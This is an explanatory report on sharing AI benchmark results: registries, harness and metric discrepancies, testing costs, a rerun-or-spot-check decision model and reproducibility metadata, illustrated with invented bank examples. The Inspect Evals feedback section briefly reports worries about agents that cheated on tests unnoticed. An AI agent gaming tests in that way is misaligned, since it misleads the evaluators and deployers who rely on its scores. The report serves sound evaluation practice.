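# Sharing AI benchmark results between organisations: reproducibility, trust and privacy

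## What sharing benchmark results involves

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure an AI system. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or messages from imaginary customers. The scoring rule turns the system's answers into a number, often the percentage it got right. Developers run benchmarks to find out what a new model can do, companies run them before buying or deploying a system, and public institutes and auditors run them to look for risks. Much of this work overlaps. Two companies that plan to use the same model may each pay for nearly the same test without learning what the other found.

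Organisations can avoid some of this repetition by sharing results. One organisation tests a system and passes on the outcome, usually through a registry, a shared catalogue of test results. Another consults the registry and decides whether it still needs to run its own test. The team behind Every Eval Ever, a public registry that opened in February 2026, estimates that rerunning the tests behind its entries would cost up to $370,000, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. That estimate leaves out the most expensive kinds of test, including tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Whether sharing saves money depends on how much the second organisation can learn from the score it receives.

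### Why the bare score is not enough

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The model's published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and professional subjects, include both 63.7 and 48.8. The two scores came from different harnesses, which are programs that give a model a benchmark's tasks and score its answers. The programmers of a harness have to decide many details, such as how to word the instructions, how many solved examples to show first, and whether to compare the model's preference among the letters A to D or among the full texts of the answers. More than two dozen harnesses exist, and IBM Research puts the gap between scores on nominally identical tests at up to 20 percentage points.

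Results also depend on the settings used to run the model. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer, and a limit on answer length can cut a model off before it reaches its conclusion. The same model may also give different outputs on different hosting providers' machines. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI institutes issued its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026, and that the guidance ties comparability to such settings and to the scoring criteria.

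Two scoring rules can also have the same name. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a lower figure is better. Batzner and colleagues list perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for the model Llama-2-7B on the same collection of texts. Both figures come from the same total error, which one program averaged over tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the other averaged over whole words.

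An agent's benchmark score also depends on its scaffold, meaning the code, tools and instructions around a model that let it act. On the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, the same authors compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, each with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model. Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with both versions, but its accuracy was substantially higher with one version and lower with the other. A score for "Claude Opus" that omits the scaffold is therefore close to meaningless.

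A reader also needs to know what languages the tasks are in, when they were written and whether the model could have seen them during training. The number of tasks limits how precise the score can be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guide *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

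The useful thing to share is an evaluation record, which consists of one stored test result and the information a reader needs to interpret it. This information includes the result's context, meaning the conditions that can change the result, such as model version, scaffold, tools, users, language, data and rules.

### An invented example: two banks

Bank A and Bank B are invented examples. Bank A wants an AI agent to answer its customers' messages and tests one on 400 tasks. The agent passes 372 of them, or 93%.

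| Language of the task (invented figures) | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 360 | 342 | 95% |
| Spanish | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 400 | 372 | 93% |

Bank B wants to deploy the same model with its own tools, and half of its customers write in Spanish.

If Bank A shares only the 93%, Bank B cannot see the problem. Nine in ten of the tasks were in English, so the overall figure is close to the English one. The breakdown by language shows a weakness that matters far more to Bank B than to Bank A. It also shows that the Spanish score is based on only 40 tasks, so an interval of the same kind as in the Canadian example runs from about 60% to 86%. With item-level results, which give the outcome of each task, Bank B could check whether the ten Spanish failures were concentrated in one type of request.

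Even full details of this test would not show how the agent handles Bank B's tools, because the test did not include them. Bank B therefore has to judge how far to rely on a result from one context when deciding about another, which is a question of trust transfer.

### Contributors, recipients and registry operators

In such an exchange, Bank A would be the contributor, the organisation that supplies a result. Contributors hope for visibility, recognition and access to what others have found. Research groups, for example, can earn co-authorship by adding substantial material to Every Eval Ever. A company with a good product has an obvious reason to publish good scores.

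The fears about sharing are more varied. Test questions lose their value if a developer trains a model on them, and an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the questions to the developer's own servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this worry and also the developer's wish to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its design and the details of its safeguards. Organisations that hold personal data have further reasons for caution. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, list three for hospitals: liability if someone steals or misuses the data, privacy law, and public reaction. They add that a hospital may carry more of the risk than the AI developer and see much less of the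 benefit. Bank A has similar worries, because its tasks might quote real customers and sharing its results would reveal to a competitor that its agent does poorly in Spanish.

The recipient, here Bank B, wants to know whether a result is good enough to act on. In interviews for *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the technical evaluators cared whether someone else could rerun the test, and all the policy staff wanted to know who had reported the score. Who reported it matters because first-party results come from the system's developer, who usually gains from a high score, while third-party results come from someone independent of the developer. A recipient may also worry that, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer could submit one version for testing and give customers another.

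A second report on the same model would help with both worries, but recipients rarely find one. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Only 181 groups of scores allowed a comparison between organisations, and in 94 of them the reports differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it does suggest that recipients should be wary of treating a lone published score as settled.

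The registry operator runs the catalogue and decides what may enter it. Operators want many contributors and comparable records, but these aims conflict, because a long list of compulsory fields would make records easier to compare but exclude most existing results. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, so its data has gaps. Averaged over the 31 reporting formats that feed the registry, only 23% of entries give the temperature setting. Operators also have to stay neutral. The EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind Every Eval Ever, sets out one approach in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Its public display of results keeps first-party and third-party scores separate, and leaves a cell empty where nobody has published a score instead of estimating one.

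One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that publishes its own scores and looks up its rivals' scores is both a contributor and a recipient.

### Three ways to pool results

Every Eval Ever is an open central store of benchmark results. Contributors gather results from leaderboards, research papers and harness logs, convert them to a common format and submit them to the public collection. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Software checks the form of each submission, including whether it lacks a required field or duplicates an existing record. The operators don't require anyone to rerun the test before they accept a result, so a record that passes these checks can still contain a wrong score. No one can overwrite an accepted record, and the operators handle mistakes through explicit corrections and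 retractions. The collection keeps conflicting results side by side, including both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B.

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, took a different approach with *Community Evals* (2026). Each score is stored in a small file in the model's repository, the folder where the publisher keeps the model. The website collects the scores automatically and ranks the models on the benchmark's page. According to *Evaluation Results*, the documentation for the feature, a file needs only the benchmark, the task and the score. Anyone may propose a score for any model, and it appears at once with a "community" label. A "verified" label means that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, a widely used harness. Model publishers can hide scores on their own pages, so the absence of a bad result there is weak evidence that none exists.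 The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores from the central store to Hugging Face model pages, each with a link back to the full record.

MedPerf, which the non-profit engineering consortium MLCommons created for medical AI, sends models to hospitals instead of collecting their patient data. A hospital downloads a model, runs it on patient records on its own premises, and reviews the scores before agreeing to release them. The central server receives the scores and a log of who ran what, but not the patient records. Karargyris and colleagues report that the organisers of a challenge on outlining brain tumours in scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Testing at many sites is useful because a model's accuracy can vary between them. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell,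 2026) cites a model that reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another.

In federated sharing, each organisation keeps its own data and systems and passes on only results or records. Of these three, only MedPerf is federated in this strict sense, because the way it runs a test enforces that separation. Every Eval Ever is centralised because it gathers records in one place, sometimes with the questions and the model's answers attached. Hugging Face calls its system "decentralized", which fairly describes who reports the scores, but all the repositories sit on one company's platform. A contributor to either could still keep its test data on its own systems and send in only totals, though neither system requires this.

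### Public results and private ones

Today's large registries hold mostly public results. Every Eval Ever draws largely on leaderboards, papers and logs that were already public, and Hugging Face displays its scores on public pages. MedPerf works with private medical data, under rules that a committee sets for each benchmark. The exchange in the invented example, where one company gives another the private record of a routine test, is still largely a proposal.

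AI developers exchange some sensitive findings. *Progress Update*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes a voluntary agreement that members have used to share information on vulnerabilities in their models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Two competing banks would also have to consider intellectual property and antitrust law, but a customer-service agent's pass rate falls outside the three categories of information above.

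Regulators have begun to ask for broader evidence from AI tests. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) presents software for the European Union's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The paper argues that these tests must produce evidence that other organisations, sectors and member states can reuse. The software was tried in an early-stage pilot within a single sandbox project.

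Work on confidentiality is also at an early stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research by a US government centre and a non-profit software developer on ways to test AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay secret. Google DeepMind (2026) has described "double-blind" evaluations, in which an outside evaluator tests a Gemini model without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. Such methods protect the two parties to a test, but a third company that wanted to use the result would still need a record of it and a reason to trust that record.

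## When a shared result can replace a new test

A shared result is worth using if the money it saves outweighs the risk that it is wrong. That saving can range from pennies to thousands of dollars, depending on what the benchmark costs to run.

### What a new test costs

Batzner and colleagues calculated their figure of up to $370,000 for Every Eval Ever from a few round numbers. They counted about 230,000 model-benchmark pairs and assumed that every benchmark has 1,000 questions, each taking 100 tokens of input and 20 of output. Two of their three estimates add 60% for a second model that grades the answers. The estimates otherwise differ only in the price of the model.

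| Assumed model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Grading model | One test | All 230,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.10 / $0.40 | No | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| Mid-priced | $3 / $15 | Yes | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| Expensive | $5 / $25 | Yes | $1.60 | $368,000 |

Batzner and colleagues consider the lowest figure unrealistic, because most models people test are larger and more expensive. The highest figure may also be too low, since many current models write long reasoning before they answer. If every answer were 2,000 tokens long instead of 20, the output alone would cost $50 per test at the top price, or $11.5 million for the whole collection.

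These totals are the cost of running every test in the registry once more. They don't show how much sharing saves, because that depends on how many of the tests someone would otherwise have repeated. A $1.60 model fee is hardly a reason to look for a shared result, but saving staff time may be a better one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built a common harness.

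Agent tests cost far more to run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks. An attempt cost about $1.84 on average, more than a whole thousand-question test in the table. An agent calls the model at least once for each step, such as reading a file or running a command, and a task can take dozens of steps. An attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with 120 for a question in the estimate above.

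*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for testing three leading models. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to fix, cost between $715 and $935. A pass through a version of the benchmark with images cost between $641 and $2,270. A team developing an agent may need dozens of passes, because it tests again after each change.

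PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, is more expensive still. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one evaluation at about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading. According to the post, these prices usually cover a single run. Running every test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, to see how much the results vary, would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

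Organisations can also save money by shortening a test. According to the same post, researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing therefore matters most for agent tests, where there are fewer other ways to save.

Published costs may be inaccurate. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its records of token use. One run with a published cost of $489.29 came to $41.76. The difference came from how the leaderboard counted cached input, which is text that a provider has already processed and charges less to reuse.

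### How much testing is duplicated

Hugging Face's post argues that AI labs, academic groups, auditors and journalists all pay for overlapping tests, but it does not count how often this happens. It also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. The post's figures don't support this for agents, because using a result twice halves the cost, and shortening an agent test already saves at least as much. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require training a new model, because there is no general way to shorten those.

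Feedback from users of Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-made tests for the Inspect AI harness, provides some direct evidence of repeated work. Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection, asked for the feedback in September 2025 and received detailed replies from six people at the UK's AI Security Institute and two at its US counterpart, CAISI. One complaint was that users did not fully trust the collection's versions of the tests, so they ran their own quality checks. They worried about crashes, poorly configured tools and agents that cheated without anyone noticing.

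Eight people are a small sample, and Arcadia Impact described their replies in a funding application. The complaint is still informative because it concerns the test software, not the scores. Two institutes that check the same software may be duplicating work even if they test different models. A shared record of who has checked which version could save some of that work. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) go further and propose a shared database of trusted results in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They write that organisations waste computing power by reproducing each other's results, but do not estimate how much.

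Public results show very little repetition. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% have results from just one party, so only about 900 pairs could contain a repeated test. If all of these were simple tests at $1.60 each, avoiding one repeat per pair would have saved less than $1,500. The agent tests among them would increase that saving.

Independent results were also harder to find for agent benchmarks, which cost the most to repeat, than for safety benchmarks. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

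The 98.2% figure covers only what organisations publish. A bank that tests a model before buying it will usually keep the result to itself, and so will its competitors. Private duplication could be much larger than public duplication, but there is no count of these private tests, so nobody can yet say how much money a registry would save by reducing it.

### Why some repetition is useful

A second test can provide useful evidence as a replication of the first. For example, Reuel and colleagues found gaps between the scores that different organisations reported. Chance may explain some of these gaps, because the study's 5% threshold doesn't account for random variation, but readers could not have seen any gap without a second report.

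Repetition is especially useful for agents, which may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Hugging Face's post cites an agent that passed 60% of tasks in a single run of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. A company that deploys such an agent needs to know both numbers. If eight organisations each ran the test once with the same set-up and shared their item-level results, they could measure this consistency without any of them having to run it eight times.

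Two matching reports are useful as replication only if they are independent. The post says an "independent reproduction" of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard arrived at a similar cost, $46,000. The paper behind that figure, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), took its costs from the leaderboard and attributes the difference between the two totals to runs added later. The totals are similar because they come from the same records, so a mistake in those records could affect both.

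Even a rerun can repeat an error. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one scaffold because benchmark data had leaked into it. They found the leak by using a language model to help examine the agent's logs. Anyone who had rerun the test with the same scaffold would probably have obtained the same inflated score and taken it as confirmation.

Recipients can get most of the value of replication from a spot check, in which they rerun a random part of the test and compare the results. Contributors to Inspect Evals already do something similar when they add a benchmark. If a full run is too expensive, they test a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the tasks, and investigate if the score is more than 5% away from the published one. Abbas and colleagues warn that using a subset adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. A spot check is therefore good at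 detecting errors that affect the whole test, but it is a poor substitute for a full run when one rare failure would be disastrous.

### Rerun, rely or check

The choice between these options depends on a few quantities, illustrated here with invented figures for the two example banks. Bank B has received Bank A's record and can repeat the whole test for $8,000 or do a spot check for $1,000. A record is "bad" if its score is wrong by enough to make Bank B deploy an agent it should have rejected. Suppose that 10% of records are bad, that a spot check catches 80% of the bad ones, and that relying on a bad one costs $60,000.

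If Bank B reruns the test, it pays $8,000 and, we assume for simplicity, always gets the correct result. If it relies on the record without checking, it pays nothing at first but has a 10% chance of losing $60,000, so its expected cost is $6,000.

If Bank B checks first, it pays $1,000 in every case. There is an 8% chance that the record is bad and the check catches it. In that case, Bank B pays $8,000 for a full rerun, which adds $640 to the expected cost. There is also a 2% chance that a bad record gets through, which adds $1,200. The total expected cost is $2,840, so checking first is the cheapest choice.

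In general, let F be the cost of a full rerun, C the cost of a spot check, p the share of bad records, d the share of those that the check catches, and L the loss from relying on a bad record. The expected costs are then:

- rerun: F
- rely: pL
- check first: C + pdF + p(1 − d)L

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input (invented starting value) | Relying is cheapest | Checking first is cheapest | Rerunning is cheapest |
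|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad records (10%) | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 38% | Above 38% |
| Loss from a bad record ($60,000) | Below $20,500 | $20,500 to $318,000 | Above $318,000 |
| Cost of a full rerun ($8,000) | Above $47,500 | About $2,400 to $47,500 | Below about $2,400 |
| Cost of a spot check ($1,000) | Above $4,160 | Below $4,160 | Never |
| Share of bad records caught (80%) | Below 19% | Above 19% | Never |

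Bank B should rerun the test if it is a cheap question-and-answer benchmark or if a mistake could cost the bank several hundred thousand dollars. Otherwise, a spot check is usually the better choice, unless it is expensive or catches very little.

If the check wrongly rejected 10% of good records, the unnecessary reruns would add $720 to the expected cost of checking. Checking would still be cheaper than relying on the records without checking, unless it wrongly rejected more than about 44% of good records.

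The share of bad records is the hardest input to estimate. The disagreements Reuel and colleagues found can't be used to estimate it, because two different scores can both be correct if the testers used different settings. The assumption that a full rerun always reveals the truth is also optimistic. Srinivasan and Menzies compared two agent runs on 48 software tasks, one costing $170.78 and the other $34.16. The cheaper run scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

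Sharing the outcome of a spot check can save the next recipient from repeating it. Before the check, 10 of every 100 records are bad. The check removes eight of them, leaving two bad records among the 92 that pass. A record that has passed therefore has about a 2.2% chance of being bad. This is just below 2.4%, the level under which relying on a record without checking it is the cheapest choice. A third bank with the same costs could use the record without another check if it trusted Bank B's work.

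Even a correct record could mislead Bank B, because these calculations leave out the differences of context between the two banks.

### How chemicals and security products avoid repeated tests

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in chemical safety. A company that sells a pesticide in several countries has to give each government evidence about the pesticide's safety, and it may have to repeat expensive studies if the countries have different test rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, addresses this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

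The system is based on a 1981 decision, which the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) summarises. Member governments must accept safety data from another country if the laboratory followed two sets of rules. The Test Guidelines set out how to do each kind of test, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how to run the laboratory and keep its records. Seven countries outside the OECD have also joined, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. Each government must accept the data but still makes its own assessment of the chemical.

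National monitoring programmes inspect the laboratories, and the OECD has experts from other countries evaluate the programmes. According to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, a government does not have to accept data from a country whose programme has not passed this evaluation. A non-OECD country that wants to join must start accepting members' data while it is still setting up its own programme. The OECD then sends three experts to evaluate the programme on site. Private companies' laboratories can also qualify, so acceptance depends on the method and the inspections and does not require a public tester.

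The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its wider chemical safety programme saves €309 million a year after costs. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of this. The OECD assumes that 11 new pesticides a year each cost €21.5 million to test and go on sale in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Testing them all once costs €236.5 million. The OECD also assumes that without the programme, each region after the first would refuse 35% of the data, and repeating those tests would cost another €206.9 million.

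That 35% comes from surveys of the industries that benefit from the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The OECD considers the figure conservative, because countries might refuse much more of the data if their methods differed. The total would change in proportion to the refusal rate, so halving that rate would halve the saving on pesticides.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement applies a similar idea to the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Other members must recognise that certificate, including members that issue none themselves. Members also periodically assess each other's certification bodies. Under the arrangement's 2014 text, the duty to recognise certificates generally extends only to level 2 of a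 seven-level scale of scrutiny, or to level 4 if the evaluation follows requirements that members developed together. A member can also refuse recognition on national security grounds. The arrangement aims to avoid duplicate evaluations, but its text does not estimate the savings.

This kind of recognition is harder for AI systems than for chemicals. A pesticide's active ingredient doesn't change after it is tested, but Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies that host AI models replace a model's weights without notice while customers keep using the same name and connection. Common Criteria certificates apply only to a specific version of a product. An AI registry could adopt the same rule, but it would work only if providers told their customers when the version changed.

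The OECD programme costs about €8.4 million a year to run, more than twenty times the highest estimate for repeating every test in Every Eval Ever. That expense makes sense when testing a single pesticide costs €21.5 million. For most AI benchmarks, a full inspection system would cost more than the repeated tests it prevented, so it would have to concentrate on the most expensive tests or those with the most serious consequences.

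Chemical regulators can use the same published method for years, but an AI model can be trained on published test questions. Testers would therefore have to keep some questions secret or replace them regularly, which makes it harder for others to repeat exactly the same test.

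## Recording a result so that others can reproduce it

Bank B can rerun or spot-check Bank A's test only if it knows how Bank A ran it. An evaluation record therefore needs reproducibility metadata, which describes the versions, settings, data, harness and environment used in the test. If each contributor chose its own fields and field names, recipients would have to interpret every record by hand.

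Every Eval Ever avoids this with a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. Software can check a record and compare it with others. Batzner and colleagues developed the schema with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and informal comments from about 110. They gave a detail its own field only if an existing harness or publication reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other testers to be able to report it. Other details go into a free-form field or stay out.

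Each record covers one run of a test on one model and may hold several scores. Most of its contents fall into five blocks: the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores, and an optional file of item-level results.

### The source of the result

One field in the source block records whether a result came from running the test or was copied from a paper or leaderboard. Without it, three copies of one published number could look like three tests that agree. Another field gives the evaluator's relationship to the model, so that recipients don't mistake a developer's own score for independent confirmation.

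The record also has separate dates for the test and for the creation of the record. A contributor may copy a score from a test that someone ran two years ago, and a reader who saw only the creation date would think the result was new. However, the schema requires only the creation date. If logs from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, don't contain a test date, the program that converts them uses the creation date instead.

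### The model and how the tester reached it

The model block contains the developer's name, the model's name and the access route. A tester may send questions to a hosted service or run the model on its own machines with a program called an inference engine. A recipient who doesn't know the route may attribute a difference in results to the model when it came from the service or the engine.

Model names also need to be consistent. In the list of most-tested models that Batzner and colleagues published, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Anyone who searched for only one spelling would miss about half of that model's results. Reuel and colleagues' tool, Evaluation Cards, reduces this problem by matching variants of a name to one identifier.

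Even a correct name may not identify the model, because a provider can give an existing name to a new model without telling anyone. For this reason, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) recommends recording the date of the run. With the date, a reader can at least check the provider's list of changes, if the provider publishes one.

### Settings and harness

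The settings block covers temperature, the maximum length of an answer, the number of answers per question and similar choices. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the schema marks it as missing. This stops software from filling the gap with a default value, which a later reader would mistake for the tester's choice.

A separate field holds the name and version of the harness. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores show why this field is needed. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, users noticed that the leaderboard's score was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran the same questions through three programs, each of which first showed the model five solved examples.

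| Program | What counted as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The letter from A to D that the model rated most probable | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| HELM | The text that the model generated, which had to match the correct letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| EleutherAI harness (January 2023) | The full answer, letter and text together, that the model rated most probable | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

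The programs also worded the questions differently. For example, the EleutherAI harness added the word "Choices" before the answers and left out a line that named the subject. Hugging Face did not measure how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the scoring.

The choice of evaluation program changed which model scored higher. LLaMA 65B was 6.6 points ahead of Falcon 40B with HELM and 3.9 points behind it with the EleutherAI harness. A reader couldn't correct for this by adding a constant to every score from one program, because LLaMA 65B scored lower with the EleutherAI harness than with HELM, while GPT-NeoX 20B scored higher.

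Naming the harness would not have been enough either, because volunteers soon changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and the two versions could give different scores. For HELM and the EleutherAI harness, Hugging Face also gave the commit, an identifier for one exact state of a program's source files.

### What the number means

The results block states the type of score, its range, and whether higher or lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good as a rate of toxic output but poor as the share of programming problems a model solves. If a test gives grades such as low, medium and high, the record also shows which number stands for each grade.

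The metric's name has to be specific as well. Perplexity has this general form:

perplexity = exp(total error ÷ number of units)

Perplexity is calculated from the total error over a text divided by its number of tokens, words or bytes. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is higher per word (8.79) than per token (5.47) because the text has fewer words than tokens, so the same error is divided by a smaller number. For OPT-6.7B, Batzner and colleagues report 12.29 per word and 10.86 per token. The gap is 3.3 for Llama-2-7B and 1.4 for OPT-6.7B, so there is no standard correction for converting between the two units.

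Suppose a company compresses Llama-2-7B to make it cheaper to run and measures a perplexity of 8.79 per word. Someone who compared this with the original model's 5.47 per token would conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even though the difference comes entirely from the units. Every Eval Ever prevents this mistake by storing word perplexity and token perplexity under different names.

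The results block can also include the number of tasks, the standard error and a confidence interval. These help readers judge whether chance could explain a small difference between two models.

### The result on each task

The optional item-level file has one row per task, with the question, the reference answer, the model's output and the score. It can also include the number of tokens, the time taken and any error message. The main record gives the number of rows and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the recipient's copy has a different checksum, the file has changed or is incomplete.

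Each row can also include a hash, a code calculated from the question and the reference answer. Identical tasks produce the same hash, and changing even one character produces a different one. Readers can therefore match tasks by their content instead of their position in a list. When Batzner and colleagues compared two runs of a product-matching benchmark, all 1,000 task numbers matched but none of the hashes did, because the runs had used different tasks.

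Hashes can also differ when the tasks are the same. The HELM converter calculates each hash from the full prompt, so adding the word "Choices" would change every hash. The EleutherAI converter keeps separate hashes for the underlying question, the prompt and the answer, so a reader can see which one differs.

If a row in an EleutherAI log has no numerical score, the converter enters zero in the item-level file and marks the answer as wrong. A fault in the scoring program could then look like a mistake by the model, so a recipient should check unexpected zeros against the model's output and any error message.

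### What an agent's record needs

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. The testers had used different scaffolds. One was the benchmark's official scaffold, but its version label now pointed to different code. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. Their proposed template for agent results includes the following details.

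| Detail | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name and exact version | Crediting the model with an improvement in the scaffold |
| Instructions | The standing instructions to the agent, or a hash of them | Comparing agents that had different instructions |
| Tools | Every tool the agent could use | Treating a missing tool as a lack of ability |
| Limits | Maximum steps, tokens or time | Treating an agent that ran out of time as one that could not do the task |
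| Attempts | Number per task and how they were combined | Comparing a single attempt with the best of many |
| Environment | Digest of the container image | Rerunning the test with different software |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and price | Assuming that equally accurate agents are equally good value |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | Counting software crashes as wrong answers |

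A container image is a packaged copy of the software environment the agent works in. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but the publisher can later move that tag to a different image. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image.

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in cost. On CocoaBench, a benchmark of mixed digital tasks, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw both reached 45.1% with the model GPT-5.4. According to figures that Batzner and colleagues collected, the full test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw, and OpenClaw took a third longer per task.

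A record also has to identify the benchmark, which for agents includes software as well as questions. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to package agent benchmarks and a registry that lists them. Each entry gives the benchmark's version, the number of tasks, the package to install, the type of environment, and the memory, disk space and graphics hardware needed. It also gives the licence for the tasks and any copyright warning, such as a note that the benchmark contains copies of real websites.

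The CUBE registry links to the site where each author publishes the benchmark package instead of storing the package itself, and registration starts an automatic check. Every package must include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that is certain to solve them. If the scripted agent fails, the fault lies in the installation or the benchmark, and the tester can find it before paying for a language model. Lacoste and colleagues had packaged only nine benchmarks by March 2026. The registry's listed fields include a version number but no container digest, so an evaluation record would still have to supply the digest.

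### A record for Bank A

Here is a short record of Bank A's test. All the entries are invented, and the ranges after the scores are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Source | Bank A ran the test on 14 September 2026. It built the agent but not the model. |
| Model and route | Model M, version of 1 August 2026, through the developer's hosted service |
| Harness | Bank A's own, version 1.3 |
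| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 2,000 tokens per reply |
| Scaffold | Bank A's own, version 2.1, with a hash of the instructions |
| Tools | Account lookup, card blocking, branch search |
| Limits and attempts | 20 steps or 5 minutes per task, one attempt |
| Environment | Container image, identified by its digest |
| Benchmark | Bank A customer messages, version 1, with 400 private tasks |
| Metric | Pass rate from 0% to 100%, higher is better |
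| Score, all tasks | 93% (90% to 95%), 372 of 400 |
| Score, English | 95% (92% to 97%), 342 of 360 |
| Score, Spanish | 75% (60% to 86%), 30 of 40 |
| Cost | $8,000 including staff time, of which $1,200 for the model |
| Item-level file | 400 rows with hashes and outcomes. Bank A withholds the messages. |

The source entry needs a full sentence because the schema's labels don't fit Bank A well. Bank A could call itself a third party, since it didn't develop the model, or choose "self", the label for contributors who ran the test themselves. Bank B couldn't tell from either label that Bank A built the scaffold and might want its agent to look good.

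Bank A also states that it is withholding the messages, so that Bank B doesn't assume they were lost. This fits the reporting guide from ISED, a Canadian government department, which advises evaluators to describe their method and configuration but withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. The hashes need protection too, because someone could guess a short, predictable message and check whether its hash matches.

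Even with this record, Bank B cannot rerun the test without the messages. It would have to write its own tasks or arrange for a check on Bank A's systems.

### A full path for each score

Leaderboards usually reduce a result to a model, a benchmark and a score, which leaves out necessary detail. In Bank A's record, for example, "Model M, Bank A customer messages, 93%" and "Model M, Bank A customer messages, 75%" are both correct, but the second score covers only the messages in Spanish.

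Evaluation Cards combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It replaces the benchmark's name with a five-level path. Reuel and colleagues illustrate the path with the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5 example | Bank A (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH | Customer service |
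| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 | Bank A customer messages |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | Spanish |
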